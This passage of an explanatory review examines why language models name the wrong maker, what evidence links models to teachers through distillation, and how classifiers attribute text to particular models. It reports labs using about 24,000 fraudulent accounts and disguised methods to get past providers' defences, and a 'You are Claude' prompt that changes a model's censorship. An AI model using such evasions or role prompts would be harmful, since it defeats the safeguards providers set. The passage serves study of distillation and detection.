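Li and colleagues attribute the wrong names to hallucination. They compared the models' outputs and found that different models usually had distinct output distributions, while versions of the same model had similar ones. If a company put its own label on ChatGPT, the relabelled model would give every answer $y$ to every prompt $x$ the same probability as the original:

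$$p_{\text{relabelled}}(y \mid x) = p_{\text{ChatGPT}}(y \mid x)$$

Samples from the two would then differ only by chance. The confused models differed by much more, so they were not relabelled copies.

But a student model trained on another model's answers would differ from it too. Even the Berkeley study's 13B student never fully matched ChatGPT's wording, and a commercial student, trained on much other data as well, would probably differ more. By Li and colleagues' criterion, Vicuna would count as hallucinating when it called itself ChatGPT. That fairly describes the false statement but doesn't explain why Vicuna produced that name, and the obvious reason is that it was trained on ChatGPT's answers.

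Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025) made the opposite assumption in *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, treating wrong names as a measure of distillation. They used adversarial questions to try to get past the answer a model has learned to give about itself. Their strict score is the share of responses in which a model falsely claims to be another known model. They scored several models in both their base versions and their instruct versions, which developers have trained further as assistants.

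| Model | Base | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.208 | 0.001 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.171 | 0.000 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.211 | 0.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.160 | 0.069 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.288 | 0.082 |

An instruct model has gone through all of its base model's training and more, so it has seen at least as much text from other models. Lee and colleagues' conclusion that base models show a higher degree of distillation therefore cannot be right if distillation means how much of that text a model has learned from. The later training changed how the models answered the question about their identity. Qwen's developers removed nearly every trace of another name, at least in the languages tested here, and Meta removed about 57% of such traces from the smaller Llama and 72% from the larger.

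The same problem affects their comparison of finished products. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and ByteDance's Doubao produced almost no suspicious responses. Lee and colleagues read this as a sign of little distillation, but thoroughly training a model to give its own name would produce the same result. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, which builds on V3, scored 0.29 to V3's 0.25, and Lee and colleagues themselves suggest that R1 had little additional identity training.

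They also found that Alibaba's closed model Qwen-Max often mentioned Claude, whereas the company's open Qwen 2.5 models mainly mentioned GPT. This difference is harder to explain by web text, because text that one company collected at about the same time should favour the same name in both. The two lines may have learned from different assistants, but outsiders cannot check this because Alibaba has not published the training data for either.

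### Where the name comes from

There are three possible explanations for why a model says it is ChatGPT or Claude. Its developer may have trained it on another model's answers. Its pretraining data may have included ordinary web pages that contain transcripts of conversations with ChatGPT. Or the model may have no name of its own and give the most probable one for an AI assistant. Identity training, in which a developer teaches a model its official name, can hide the effects of all three.

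The most useful experiment so far is in *Model self identification could be subliminally transferred* (2026). The researchers took 1,000 everyday prompts from a dataset with human-written answers and had several commercial models (the teachers) answer them too. They removed every example that mentioned a model, a company or AI. Then they fine-tuned open models on each set of answers and asked them 22 questions about their identity, eight times each. The table gives the results for the base model OLMo 3 32B. The last column, calculated from the others, compares the odds of naming the teacher's family after training on the teacher's answers with the odds after training on the human answers.

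| Teacher | Family named before fine-tuning | After people's answers | After the teacher's answers | Change in odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 25.6% | 45.5% | 70.5% | × 2.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.0% | 2.8% | 52.8% | × 39 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.0% | 2.8% | 54.0% | × 41 |

A student model can therefore learn to call itself Claude from answers that never contain the name. People who doubt the distillation explanation often point out that a company could easily replace "Claude" with its own model's name before training. That would remove the explicit statements, but this evidence suggests the student could still learn the habit from the style of the remaining text.

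Unlike subliminal learning from number sequences, this effect was strong even between model families, and the signal was visible in the text. When the researchers had another model rewrite Sonnet 4's answers in a "caveman" style and remove the formatting, nearly all of the effect disappeared in two of the three student models. In the third, DeepSeek-V3.1, 28 of the effect's original 66 percentage points remained, so the content of the answers also mattered for that model.

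The researchers think that the students had learned during pretraining which assistants write in which way. In the notation of Bayes' rule, with $s$ for the style of the answers and $C$ for the proposition that Claude is the speaker,

$$\frac{P(C \mid s)}{P(\neg C \mid s)} = \frac{P(s \mid C)}{P(s \mid \neg C)} \times \frac{P(C)}{P(\neg C)}$$

The last factor is low for Claude, because web text mentions other assistants much more often, but Claude's style is distinctive enough to make up for it. Nobody has shown that a network carries out such a calculation, but several results are consistent with it. The effect was stronger in base models with more recent training text, and absent in Pythia, whose training text predates ChatGPT. The students also tended to name older, better-known members of the teacher's family instead of the teacher itself, as one would expect if they had learned about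 those models from web text.

Training on answers written by people, with no AI-written text, also made OLMo name a GPT model more often, in 45.5% of its replies, up from 25.6%. Part of the increase came from naming any model more often, in 62.5% of replies instead of 50.0%, but GPT's share of the names also rose, from 51.1% to 72.7%. Learning to answer questions was enough to make the model describe itself more like ChatGPT. OLMo 3's pretraining data mentions ChatGPT 62.8 million times and DeepSeek 65,831 times, a ratio of more than 900 to one, which helps explain why the model gives ChatGPT's name when it has to supply one.

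A model's claim to be ChatGPT is therefore weak evidence about its fine-tuning data. DeepSeek-V3 and Grok could both have learned the name from the web. The experiment was small, with one training run for each combination and an untuned learning rate, but the gap between 25.6% and 45.5% is large enough to support this conclusion.

Kimi's answers are more informative because they name Claude, when the most probable name would be ChatGPT. One possible cause is selective identity training. Developers know about the ChatGPT problem, and if they train a model not to use that name, the next most likely name may replace it. Greenblatt's probes give this some support. Berczi and Kim report that K3's hidden reasoning mentioned OpenAI as a creator to avoid claiming three times as often as Anthropic. Training on Claude's answers would explain the name more directly, and both causes could easily have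 contributed.

Greenblatt also began answers for K3 to continue, and it produced dated identifiers such as "claude-opus-4-5-20251101", which real Claude models never give when describing themselves. Developers type these strings into their programs, so they are common in code and in records of API use. K3 probably did not learn them from Claude's descriptions of itself, though it may have seen records that kept Claude's answers next to the model's identifier.

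Berczi and Kim then tested whether K3 had learned Claude as a separate character and not only as a name. If so, the instruction "You are Claude" should bring that character out. K3 accepted the instruction in only five of ten trials, and its behaviour hardly changed. In a set of test scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.6 opened 88% of its answers with a phrase like "I want to be direct with you". K3 did so in 11%, whether or not it had been told it was Claude, and GPT-5.2 never did. Berczi and Kim chose these phrases by hand and call the analysis exploratory. Their best guess is that any Claude material in K3's training merged into its single default character.

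The instruction had a much larger effect on GLM 5.2, which had named itself correctly. When told that it was Claude, it gave uncensored answers to 85% of questions on topics sensitive in China, compared with 17% by default. The figure was also high when the researchers told it only that a Western company had developed it, so the change may not have come from Claude's answers. When told that it was Kimi, Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted this all ten times.

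Even when a model names itself correctly, it may be doing little more than repeating a name it was trained on. For *LLMs don't know who they are*, Variengien (2026) asked the latest Claude and OpenAI models to identify themselves without a system prompt. They identified the right family but not their tier (Haiku, Sonnet or Opus, for instance) or version, which the system prompt supplies in the companies' own chat products. When Variengien let the models use the web and run code to test themselves, their guesses changed mostly because they worked out when their training data ended and assumed they must be a model released after that date. He suspects that models' ideas about themselves come more from pretraining data about earlier models than from their own behaviour.

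### What developers have disclosed

Records of the training data are better evidence, where they exist. In the *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), Abdin, Aneja and colleagues at Microsoft write that earlier Phi models largely distilled GPT-4's abilities. Phi-4 still relied heavily on generated text, which made up 40% of its pretraining mix, but they argue that it went beyond its teacher, since it beat GPT-4 on science and mathematics questions. In the preference stage, GPT-4o wrote some of the competing answers and judged them. The fine-tuning data included examples about the model's identity.

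Phi-4 is a useful check on Lee and colleagues' method because its developer openly names an OpenAI model as its teacher. Phi-4 was one of the eight models in their main identity test, but the three they single out for the most suspicious responses are GLM-4-Plus, Qwen-Max and DeepSeek-V3. A test that ranked models by how much they had learned from OpenAI's answers should have put Phi-4 near the top.

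Open recipes give more detail. In *Tülu 3* (2024), Lambert, Morrison and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 on about 940,000 prompts. GPT-4o wrote many of the answers, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote solutions to programming problems. Other data came from people, including some Open Assistant conversations. GPT-4o also rated the answers used for preference training. The team added a small set of examples to teach the model that its name was Tülu.

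A year later, the same institute trained Olmo 3 on output from a different set of models. DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B generated much of the worked reasoning in its fine-tuning data. For preference pairs, the developers took the better answer from a large Qwen 3 model and the worse one from a very small model in the same family. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 still supplied answers for the version that responds without a long chain of reasoning.

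So when an OLMo Instruct model calls itself ChatGPT, it names only one of its several teachers and none of the Chinese ones. It might use the name even without an OpenAI teacher, since OLMo 3's base model became more likely to use that name after training on 1,000 human-written answers. The developers had also filtered out mentions of other companies, but this did not stop the Instruct model from calling itself ChatGPT.

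DeepSeek said in its December 2024 technical report that V3's fine-tuning data came from the company's own models. An internal version of R1 supplied the data for reasoning problems, and DeepSeek-V2.5 supplied the data for writing and simple questions, with people checking the answers. When *Nature* published the R1 paper in September 2025, DeepSeek added that V3's base model had learned from ordinary web pages and e-books, that some of those pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, and that the company had not deliberately added synthetic text from OpenAI in the last phase of pretraining. xAI had given nearly the same explanation for Grok. The OLMo results make it a plausible explanation of why V3 called itself ChatGPT, but only the company's word supports it as a full account of DeepSeek's data.

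### Accusations and replies

OpenAI does not accept that account. In a February 2026 memo to the US House of Representatives' select committee on China, it accused DeepSeek of continuing efforts to "free-ride" on the abilities of American models, and said it had detected new, disguised methods of getting around its defences (Bloomberg report in Taipei Times, 2026). OpenAI had begun raising the matter privately soon after R1 came out.

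In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. VentureBeat's *Anthropic says DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used 24,000 fake accounts* reports that MiniMax alone was responsible for over 13 million of them. Anthropic said it had linked one campaign to Moonshot because details in the requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also said it had caught MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training.

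None of the three labs had replied publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. Mahmood said in written testimony to the House committee in April 2026 that Google and xAI had also accused Chinese companies of the same practice.

The dispute reached the White House in July, when the official Michael Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on a large scale, according to *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026). China rejected the claim and insisted that its AI sector had progressed independently, according to *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (The News International, 2026). This response was about the whole sector and did not address what Moonshot trained on. Researchers quoted in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP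 theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) objected that the distillation claim lacked evidence, and some pointed to K3's technical innovations.

A developer can innovate and also distill from another company's model. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, argues in *On Kimi K3, its capabilities and related discontents* (2026) that distillation from Claude is clearly part of the explanation for K3, but nowhere near all of it. He gives much of the credit to the model's size, 2.8 trillion parameters. This seems reasonable, though it is one observer's judgement, based on the model's behaviour and circumstantial evidence.

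K3 has identified itself as Claude, but this adds little to the case about Fable 5 because earlier Kimi models did the same. Moonshot released one of them, K2, in 2025, before Fable 5 existed. At most, the name supports the broader accusation that Moonshot had used Claude's text for some time.

Anthropic's account records are stronger evidence than a model's statements about itself, because they directly document the collection of answers. But Anthropic has published only a summary of them, and it competes with the companies it accuses. Even the complete records would show only who collected answers, and perhaps what kind, not how many of those answers reached the training data or what share of it they accounted for.

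### Whether ChatGPT is still the main teacher

OpenAI's models were by far the main teacher for open models in early 2023. That is probably no longer true, although nobody has a complete list of which models are trained on which. GPT-4o was still the most prominent teacher in the open recipes of late 2024. By late 2025, developers could take reasoning data from DeepSeek and Qwen, whose models they could run themselves and whose licences generally allowed it. The accusations of 2026 mostly concern Claude. Anthropic describes campaigns aimed at programming, the use of software tools and worked reasoning, for which the polite chat answers of 2023 would be of little use.

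ChatGPT's older answers, however, remain on the web and in the datasets that developers reuse, and new base models still learn from them before anyone chooses a teacher model.

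## Whether a classifier can tell one model's text from another's

When Sun and colleagues applied their classifier to released models, it nearly always identified which one had written an answer, even though many models had learned from ChatGPT's answers, directly or through the web.

### The test

They gave every model the same UltraChat prompts and collected 11,000 answers from each, so the classifier couldn't identify a model by the topic of its answers. They built the classifier from LLM2vec, an embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers, and added a layer that converts those numbers into one score per candidate model. They fine-tuned the whole classifier on 10,000 answers from each candidate and tested it on the remaining 1,000. For base models, they used prompts from a collection of web text instead.

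| Candidates | Accuracy | Guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Five chat models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3 | 97.1% | 20% |
| Four instruct models: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B | 96.3% | 25% |
| The base versions of those four | 87.3% | 25% |

The last row shows that models already have recognizable habits before any training as assistants. Most of the errors in that row probably came from confusing Llama with Qwen. A classifier choosing between just those two base models was right 81.7% of the time, compared with at least 95.7% for every other pair. For the instruct versions of Llama and Qwen, accuracy was 97.8%. The prompts were different, so the comparison is loose, but there is no sign that assistant training made these two models harder to tell apart.

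Models from the same family are harder to tell apart. The classifier picked the right one of four Qwen2.5 sizes 59.8% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) reports a similar gap for text that models produced with almost no prompt. A simple classifier identified the right family in 80.4% of cases but the right model in only 49.6%.

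Sun and colleagues also checked whether the classifier was responding to how they had sampled the answers. They generated text from one Llama model with four sampling methods and trained classifiers to tell the methods apart in pairs. The best classifier was 59.6% accurate, against 50% for guessing, so differences in sampling can't explain much of the main result.

### Which features identify a model

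To find out what the classifier relied on, the researchers altered the answers and trained a new classifier on each altered version. The figures below are for the five chat models.

| Version of the answers | What remains | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Everything | 97.1% |
| Punctuation, markdown and extra spaces removed | Words in order | 95.1% |
| The same words, shuffled | Word choice and length | 88.9% |
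| Letters shuffled | Letter frequencies and length | 39.1% |
| All text except markdown replaced by "xxx" | Layout | 73.1% |
| Paraphrased by another model | Content, mostly in new words | 91.4% |
| Translated into Chinese | Content, in another language | 91.8% |
| Summarized in one paragraph | Main points | 58.1% |

These percentages overlap, so they can't be added up. A classifier can identify the model behind most answers from word choice alone or from layout alone, because a model that favors certain words also tends to favor certain lists and headings. Telling the four instruct models to write plain text without lists or bold type lowered the classifier's accuracy only from 96.3% to 91.4%.

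Sun and colleagues conclude from the paraphrases and translations that meaning matters more than exact wording. This slightly overstates the case, because a paraphrase can keep the number of points, their order and the amount of detail, which are partly matters of style. The summaries remove more of the style, so they better test whether the models' answers differ in content. The 58.1% accuracy on summaries suggests that they do, though content is much less distinctive than wording.

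In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) removed more by having a model paraphrase whole answers, then cutting words from the beginning and end and stripping out formatting, capitals and punctuation. The classifier's accuracy in choosing among eight model families fell from 81.4% on the original text to 55.9%, still far above the 12.5% expected from guessing. Their starting accuracy was lower partly because they used a simpler classifier and only 799 prompts.

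Sun and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell the models' answers apart by the frequencies of single words and two-word phrases, and it was right 85.5% of the time. The words and phrases it gave the most weight included "certainly", "such as" and "overall" for ChatGPT (here GPT-4o), and "here", "according to" and "based on" for Claude. ChatGPT often put a heading above its answer and set the key point of each numbered item in bold, while Claude used plainer lists. Claude also used "the", "and", "to" and "of" much less often than the other four models. The first token of an answer was enough for an accuracy of about 50%, which is unsurprising because one model often starts with "Certainly".

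Open models had copied "certainly" and "overall" in 2023, and in late 2024 these words were still more typical of ChatGPT than of its main competitors.

### Why small differences are enough

An accuracy of 97% does not require models to write very differently, because an answer contains hundreds of tokens and each can add a little evidence. Suppose that model A or model B wrote a text and that both are equally likely beforehand. After $n$ tokens, the logarithm of the odds in favor of A is

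$$\sum_{j=1}^{n} \log \frac{p_A(t_j \mid t_1, \dots, t_{j-1})}{p_B(t_j \mid t_1, \dots, t_{j-1})}$$

If A did write the text, each term is on average the KL divergence between the two models' predictions at that point. Let this be 0.02 nats per token, where a nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms. That is about the difference between a fair coin and one that lands heads 60% of the time:

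$$0.6 \ln\frac{0.6}{0.5} + 0.4 \ln\frac{0.4}{0.5} \approx 0.02$$

If each token provides an average of 0.02 nats of evidence about which of two models wrote a text, a few tokens are not enough to tell the models apart. But 300 tokens provide $300 \times 0.02 = 6$ nats on average, which corresponds to odds of $e^6 \approx 403$ to 1.

Individual texts will give more or less evidence than this. If the tokens are independent and the differences are small, the variance of each term is about twice its mean, or 0.04. The total then has a mean of $0.02n$ and a standard deviation of $0.2\sqrt{n}$. The probability that it favors the right model is roughly $\Phi(0.1\sqrt{n})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

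| Tokens | Average evidence (nats) | Corresponding odds | Texts assigned correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 76% |
| 100 | 2 | 7.4 to 1 | 84% |
| 300 | 6 | 403 to 1 | 96% |
| 600 | 12 | 163,000 to 1 | 99% |

An ideal classifier would therefore be right about 96% of the time on 300-token answers from two models that differ as little as the two coins. High accuracy shows that the differences are consistent, but a reader may not notice them.

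Real tokens depend on one another, and some carry more evidence than others. The first word can be very informative, but once an answer has started a numbered list, most models will continue it in much the same way. Accuracy still rises with length, as the calculation suggests, though in Sun and colleagues' test it levelled off after about 256 tokens. In Modarres and colleagues' test on heavily altered text, accuracy was about 50% with the whole answer and 22% to 27% with 50 words, depending on which part of the answer they came from.

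### New kinds of text and newer models

Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Behind the Text?*, built a classifier called ATLAS around a similar comparison of probabilities. Starting from one copy of Qwen2.5 7B, they trained a small set of added weights for each model family, so that each set predicts that family's text. ATLAS then compares the probabilities that the different sets assign to every token of an unknown text. In its simplest form, the score of family $k$ for token $t$ is

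$$r_{k,t} = \prod_{j \neq k} \min\!\left(\frac{p_k(t)}{p_j(t)},\, 1\right)$$

and the family with the highest average score wins. Summing the log-probabilities would be closer to the calculation above, but then a few tokens that one set of weights happened to find very improbable could decide the result. Here no token can count for more than 1. In a smaller trial, this limit raised accuracy on newer model versions from 78.2% to 82.8%.

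Ko and colleagues trained ATLAS and a version of Sun and colleagues' classifier on short texts from GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral and Llama, using the oldest of four versions of each. They then tested them on a different kind of text, a newer model version, or both. Random guessing among the five model families would be right 20% of the time.

| Test texts | Sun and colleagues' method | ATLAS |
|---|---|---|
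| Same kinds of text, same versions | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| Patents and Stack Exchange posts, same versions | 95.0% | 98.0% |
| Same kinds of text, newer versions | 72.0% | 84.3% |
| Both changed | 65.3% | 74.3% |

Classifiers have more trouble with a new version of a model than with a new subject. ATLAS assigned 32.5% of texts from newer Gemini versions and 13.7% of those from newer GPT versions to Claude, but still recognized more than 92% of Claude's own. A company's fingerprint therefore changes over time, which complicates any search for ChatGPT's influence. A student model trained on ChatGPT's answers from 2023 might resemble that year's version but no later one.

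A classifier's accuracy also depends on the task. Modarres and colleagues tested a classifier on five kinds of task after training it on other prompts. It identified which model wrote 95.3% of arguments and pieces of advice, but only 35.9% of rewritten texts and 39.4% of texts that combined supplied sources. When the prompt already contains most of the content, a model has fewer choices to make, so its text has fewer features that distinguish it from another model's.

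### The nearest remaining model

Sun and colleagues also tried to measure which models resemble one another. They added Microsoft's Phi-4 to the five chat models, then left out each of the six in turn, trained a classifier on the other five, and ran it on the omitted model's answers. The classifiers assigned 82.8% of Grok's answers to ChatGPT, and tended to assign Claude's and Gemini's to ChatGPT as well. They assigned 76.0% of DeepSeek's answers and 55.9% of ChatGPT's to Phi-4.

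It is tempting to read these figures as a family tree, but the classifier cannot answer "none". It turns its scores $s_k$ into probabilities by

$$P(k \mid x) = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

where the sum covers the five remaining models. The probabilities always add up to 1, so even a letter written by a person would go to one of the five. Training also teaches the classifier only what separates those five from each other. If one of them used far more headings than the rest, it might attract any outsider that used many headings, however different the outsider's sentences were.

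The results also don't show which model learned from which. Microsoft trained Phi-4 partly on GPT-4o's text, which would explain why the classifier attributed ChatGPT's answers to Phi-4, but a reader who saw only the percentages might conclude that ChatGPT had learned from Phi-4. The classifier attributed DeepSeek's answers mainly to Phi-4, even though ChatGPT was also an option. DeepSeek-V3 and Phi-4 appeared in the same month, so neither is likely to have learned from the other. They may have learned from similar sources, or they may share a few features that the other four models lack.

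### Finding a student's teacher

A fairer test uses students whose teachers are known. Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught You That?*, trained copies of GPT-2 on the outputs of five open models and tried to identify each copy's teacher. Two obvious methods failed. Measuring how similar the student's text was to each teacher's gave results close to chance, and choosing the teacher that assigned the student's text the highest probability often picked the wrong one.

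Wadhwa and colleagues got better results from grammar. They reduced sentences to sequences of four parts of speech, so that "a wide range of" becomes determiner, adjective, noun, preposition. They trained a classifier to identify the teachers by their most common sequences, then ran it on the students' text. On seven datasets it identified the right teacher 51% to 71% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. This is direct evidence that a student picks up its teacher's sentence patterns, which Sun and colleagues had only inferred. However, GPT-2 is a very weak student, and Wadhwa and colleagues are unsure how useful these accuracies are in practice.

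Ko and colleagues had more success with recent models. They trained a version of ATLAS only on text from GPT, Claude and Gemini, and tested it on six public models whose makers name a teacher from one of those families. ATLAS assigned the largest share of each model's texts, between 63.3% and 93.6%, to the teacher's family. Two of the six models had the same base model, Qwen3 8B. ATLAS assigned 93.6% of the texts to GPT when the teacher was GPT-5.2, but only 30.6% when it was Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the base model can't explain the difference.

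Even when distillation succeeds, the student model's text still differs from its teacher's. Modarres and colleagues compared three distilled models with their teachers, and their classifier could tell student from teacher between 74.6% and 99.6% of the time.

When an earlier version of the student is available, a more sensitive method is possible. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, measured how much better the student $S$ predicts a candidate teacher's text than an earlier reference model $R$ does:

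$$f = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \big[\log p_S(t_j \mid t_1, \dots, t_{j-1}) - \log p_R(t_j \mid t_1, \dots, t_{j-1})\big]$$

where every prediction also takes account of the prompt. The subtraction matters because some teachers write text that almost any model finds easy to predict. Without it, the method never found the right teacher when that was Qwen3 8B or GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI. With it, the method picked the true teacher out of four for all 19 students that the researchers had trained themselves, and out of ten for seven public models taught by DeepSeek-R1. In one trial, 32 training examples were enough.

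The method has several weaknesses:

- It needs the teacher's reasoning. When Rawat and colleagues used only R1's final answers, it identified none of the seven students correctly.
- It is much better at choosing among teachers than at deciding whether any of them was involved. For that second question, it detected only one of seven students taught by Llama 3.3, which doesn't write out long reasoning. When the researchers set the threshold without examples from the teacher in question, accuracy was 60.5%, in a test where half the cases were positive.
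- Unusual instructions to the teacher can hide the match. A special prompt format for Llama 3.3 cut accuracy from 100% to 50%, though adding samples of the student's own writing brought it back to 75%.

In *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference*, Chen and Du (2026) test whether a model was distilled from a given teacher. They train "shadow" models, some on the teacher's reasoning and some without it, to learn what scores to expect in each case. Their test detected every distilled model at a significance level of 0.02, but they tried only one teacher and one kind of student. The test also requires the teacher's reasoning, which the makers of closed models often hide.

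### Models with no disclosed teacher

Ko and colleagues also ran their three-family ATLAS on models whose teachers, if any, are unknown. It assigned 90.6% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's texts and 92.2% of Grok 4.7's to GPT, and it assigned 84.7% of GLM 5.2's texts and 85.2% of Kimi K2.6's to Claude.

Unlike the leave-one-out classifier, this version can reject a text. It does so when none of the three sets of added weights predicts the text better than plain Qwen2.5. It rejected 68% and 75% of texts from two models with no reported link to the three families, but at most 0.4% of those from the newer models just named. This difference may not be due to distillation, because the two unrelated models, Falcon3 7B and Granite 3.0 8B, are small models from 2024. A large model from 2026 might avoid rejection merely because it writes like other recent assistants, and Ko and colleagues had no large recent model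 known to be independent for comparison.

The list of candidates matters a lot, as the results for Kimi K2.6 show. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave leading models a single story, news article or opinion piece and asked which model had written it, without offering a list. Claude Fable 5.2 correctly named Moonshot as the source of 77% of K2.6's texts. ATLAS, which lacked Moonshot as an option, had assigned most of its K2.6 texts to Claude. The two studies used different texts, but a model can evidently be closest to Claude among three families and still have its own recognizable style.

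Desai and colleagues used texts from 34 models made by 11 companies. The table shows how often each of the three best guessers named the right company.

| Model guessing | Texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI | Texts from the other eight companies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 35.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97.8% | 19.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 12.0% |

These models had presumably learned how the big companies' models write from their own training text, since they did not receive 10,000 labeled answers for the task. Identifying exact versions was much harder. Fable 5.2 named the right model for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026, and usually named an older model from the same company.

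Its mistakes on the smaller companies are ambiguous for the same reason. All three guessers attributed at least 89% of texts by Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 to Claude. Fable 5.2's knowledge ends in June 2026, before K3's release, so it could hardly have recognized K3 and may have fallen back on a familiar name. Desai and colleagues found that, for most open models the guessers mistook for Claude, the reasons they gave included few of Claude's typical traits, which suggests a fallback. The guessers cited many more of these traits for K3 and GLM-5.3, including the same dry wit, and had found them far less often in earlier Kimi and GLM models. A separate statistical comparison of style showed the same shift, even after the researchers removed features common to recent models.

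This makes it more likely that K3's writing moved towards Claude's, which fits with its answers identifying it as Claude. The guessers also found several of GPT's traits in Grok 4.7 and in recent Qwen and MiniMax models. For Grok, Desai and colleagues also cite Elon Musk's court testimony that xAI "partly" distilled OpenAI's models, which goes further than the accident the company described in 2023.

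Rawat and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 most closely matched OpenAI's o1 and an early version of Alibaba's QwQ. They call this result preliminary, and one of them works at OpenAI, which has accused DeepSeek of distillation. The same method also linked OpenAI's GPT-OSS to R1 and QwQ. That match doesn't show which model learned from which, because the researchers had no suitable earlier version to use as a reference and used GPT-2 instead, and because R1 and QwQ may themselves have learned from o1.

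## How similar different models' answers are

Other researchers have directly measured how similar different models' answers are, which a classifier's accuracy doesn't show. Two answers can be alike in their ideas, their style or both, and many published similarity scores mix the two. Suppose two models each write a metaphor about time. If both compare it to a river, they share an idea, even if one writes a single sentence and the other uses a heading and three bullet points. If one compares time to a river and the other to a thief, their answers can still be alike in style, for example because both use bullet points.

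### Similarity to GPT-4o

Lee and colleagues, who treated wrong names as a sign of distillation, also compared models' answers with those of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, using general reasoning tasks, mathematics problems and prompts from ShareGPT. Another language model marked how similar each answer was to GPT-4o's, giving separate marks from 0 to 2 for style (formality, word choice, punctuation), logical structure and content, then an overall mark from 1 to 5. The table shows the overall marks for some of the models, next to a simpler measure of how many two-word phrases their answers shared with GPT-4o's.

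| Model | Overall similarity to GPT-4o | Overlap in two-word phrases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 version | 4.240 | 0.269 |
| Qwen-Max | 4.174 | 0.252 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4.102 | 0.220 |
| Phi-4 | 4.045 | 0.277 |
| GLM-4-Plus | 4.045 | 0.233 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.740 | 0.189 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3.628 | 0.213 |

Qwen-Max's answers were almost as similar to GPT-4o's as those of a GPT-4o version from three months earlier. Lee and colleagues interpret high similarity scores as a sign of distillation. To check the measure, they fine-tuned a small Qwen model on the evaluation data itself, and its score on the reasoning tasks rose from 3.55 after one pass to 4.22 after three. So imitation raises the score, but a high score can have other causes.

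Models' answers can also be similar because they are correct. Two models that solve a mathematics problem by the standard method will agree on the content and order of the steps, whatever text they learned from. On the mathematics problems, Phi-4 scored 4.40, higher than the May version of GPT-4o at 4.31. DeepSeek-V3's separate scores on these problems fit this explanation. It scored 1.63 for content and 1.59 for style, while the older GPT-4o scored 1.58 and 1.85. DeepSeek-V3 was slightly closer to the reference in content than OpenAI's own model, but clearly further away in style. A model that had mainly picked up GPT-4o's phrasing should show the opposite pattern.

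Lee and colleagues also scored some models with a known teacher, the Llama and Qwen models that DeepSeek fine-tuned on R1's output. With R1 as the reference, the highest score among them was 3.78 on the mathematics problems. Llama 3.1 70B, which they present as a case of low distillation, scored 3.73 against GPT-4o on problems from the same collection. R1 scored 4.68 against OpenAI's o1-preview. If these scores measured distillation, R1 would have learned far more from o1-preview than the models fine-tuned on R1's output learned from R1.

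The phrase overlap may be more informative. On that measure, Phi-4, which learned from GPT-4o's text, ranks first, ahead of even the older GPT-4o, while DeepSeek-V3 is barely above Llama. But one model known to have learned from GPT-4o's text is not enough to validate the method, and both measures lack a comparison with a capable model that certainly learned nothing from OpenAI's text.

### The Artificial Hivemind

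When a prompt has no correct answer, models can't be giving similar answers just because they are all correct. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,070 such prompts from logs of real conversations with GPT-4. The collection, Infinity-Chat, includes requests for jokes, slogans, stories and advice. They tested more than 70 models on 100 of the prompts and describe 25 models in detail. Each model answered every prompt 50 times, with randomness set fairly high.

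The researchers used an embedding model to turn each answer into a vector that mostly represents its meaning. The similarity of two answers with vectors $a$ and $b$ is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

Similarity is 1 when the vectors point the same way and near 0 when they are unrelated. Answers to randomly chosen prompts had a similarity between 0.1 and 0.2. When one model answered the same prompt 50 times, the average similarity among its answers exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases, which Jiang and colleagues call intra-model repetition. They were more worried about inter-model homogeneity, the similarity between different models' answers, which averaged between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.82 with Qwen-Max and 0.81 with GPT-4o.

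Some answers also shared their wording. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a collection of phone cases. Two Qwen models once produced the same motto word for word, but both come from Alibaba, so this is weaker evidence of agreement across companies.

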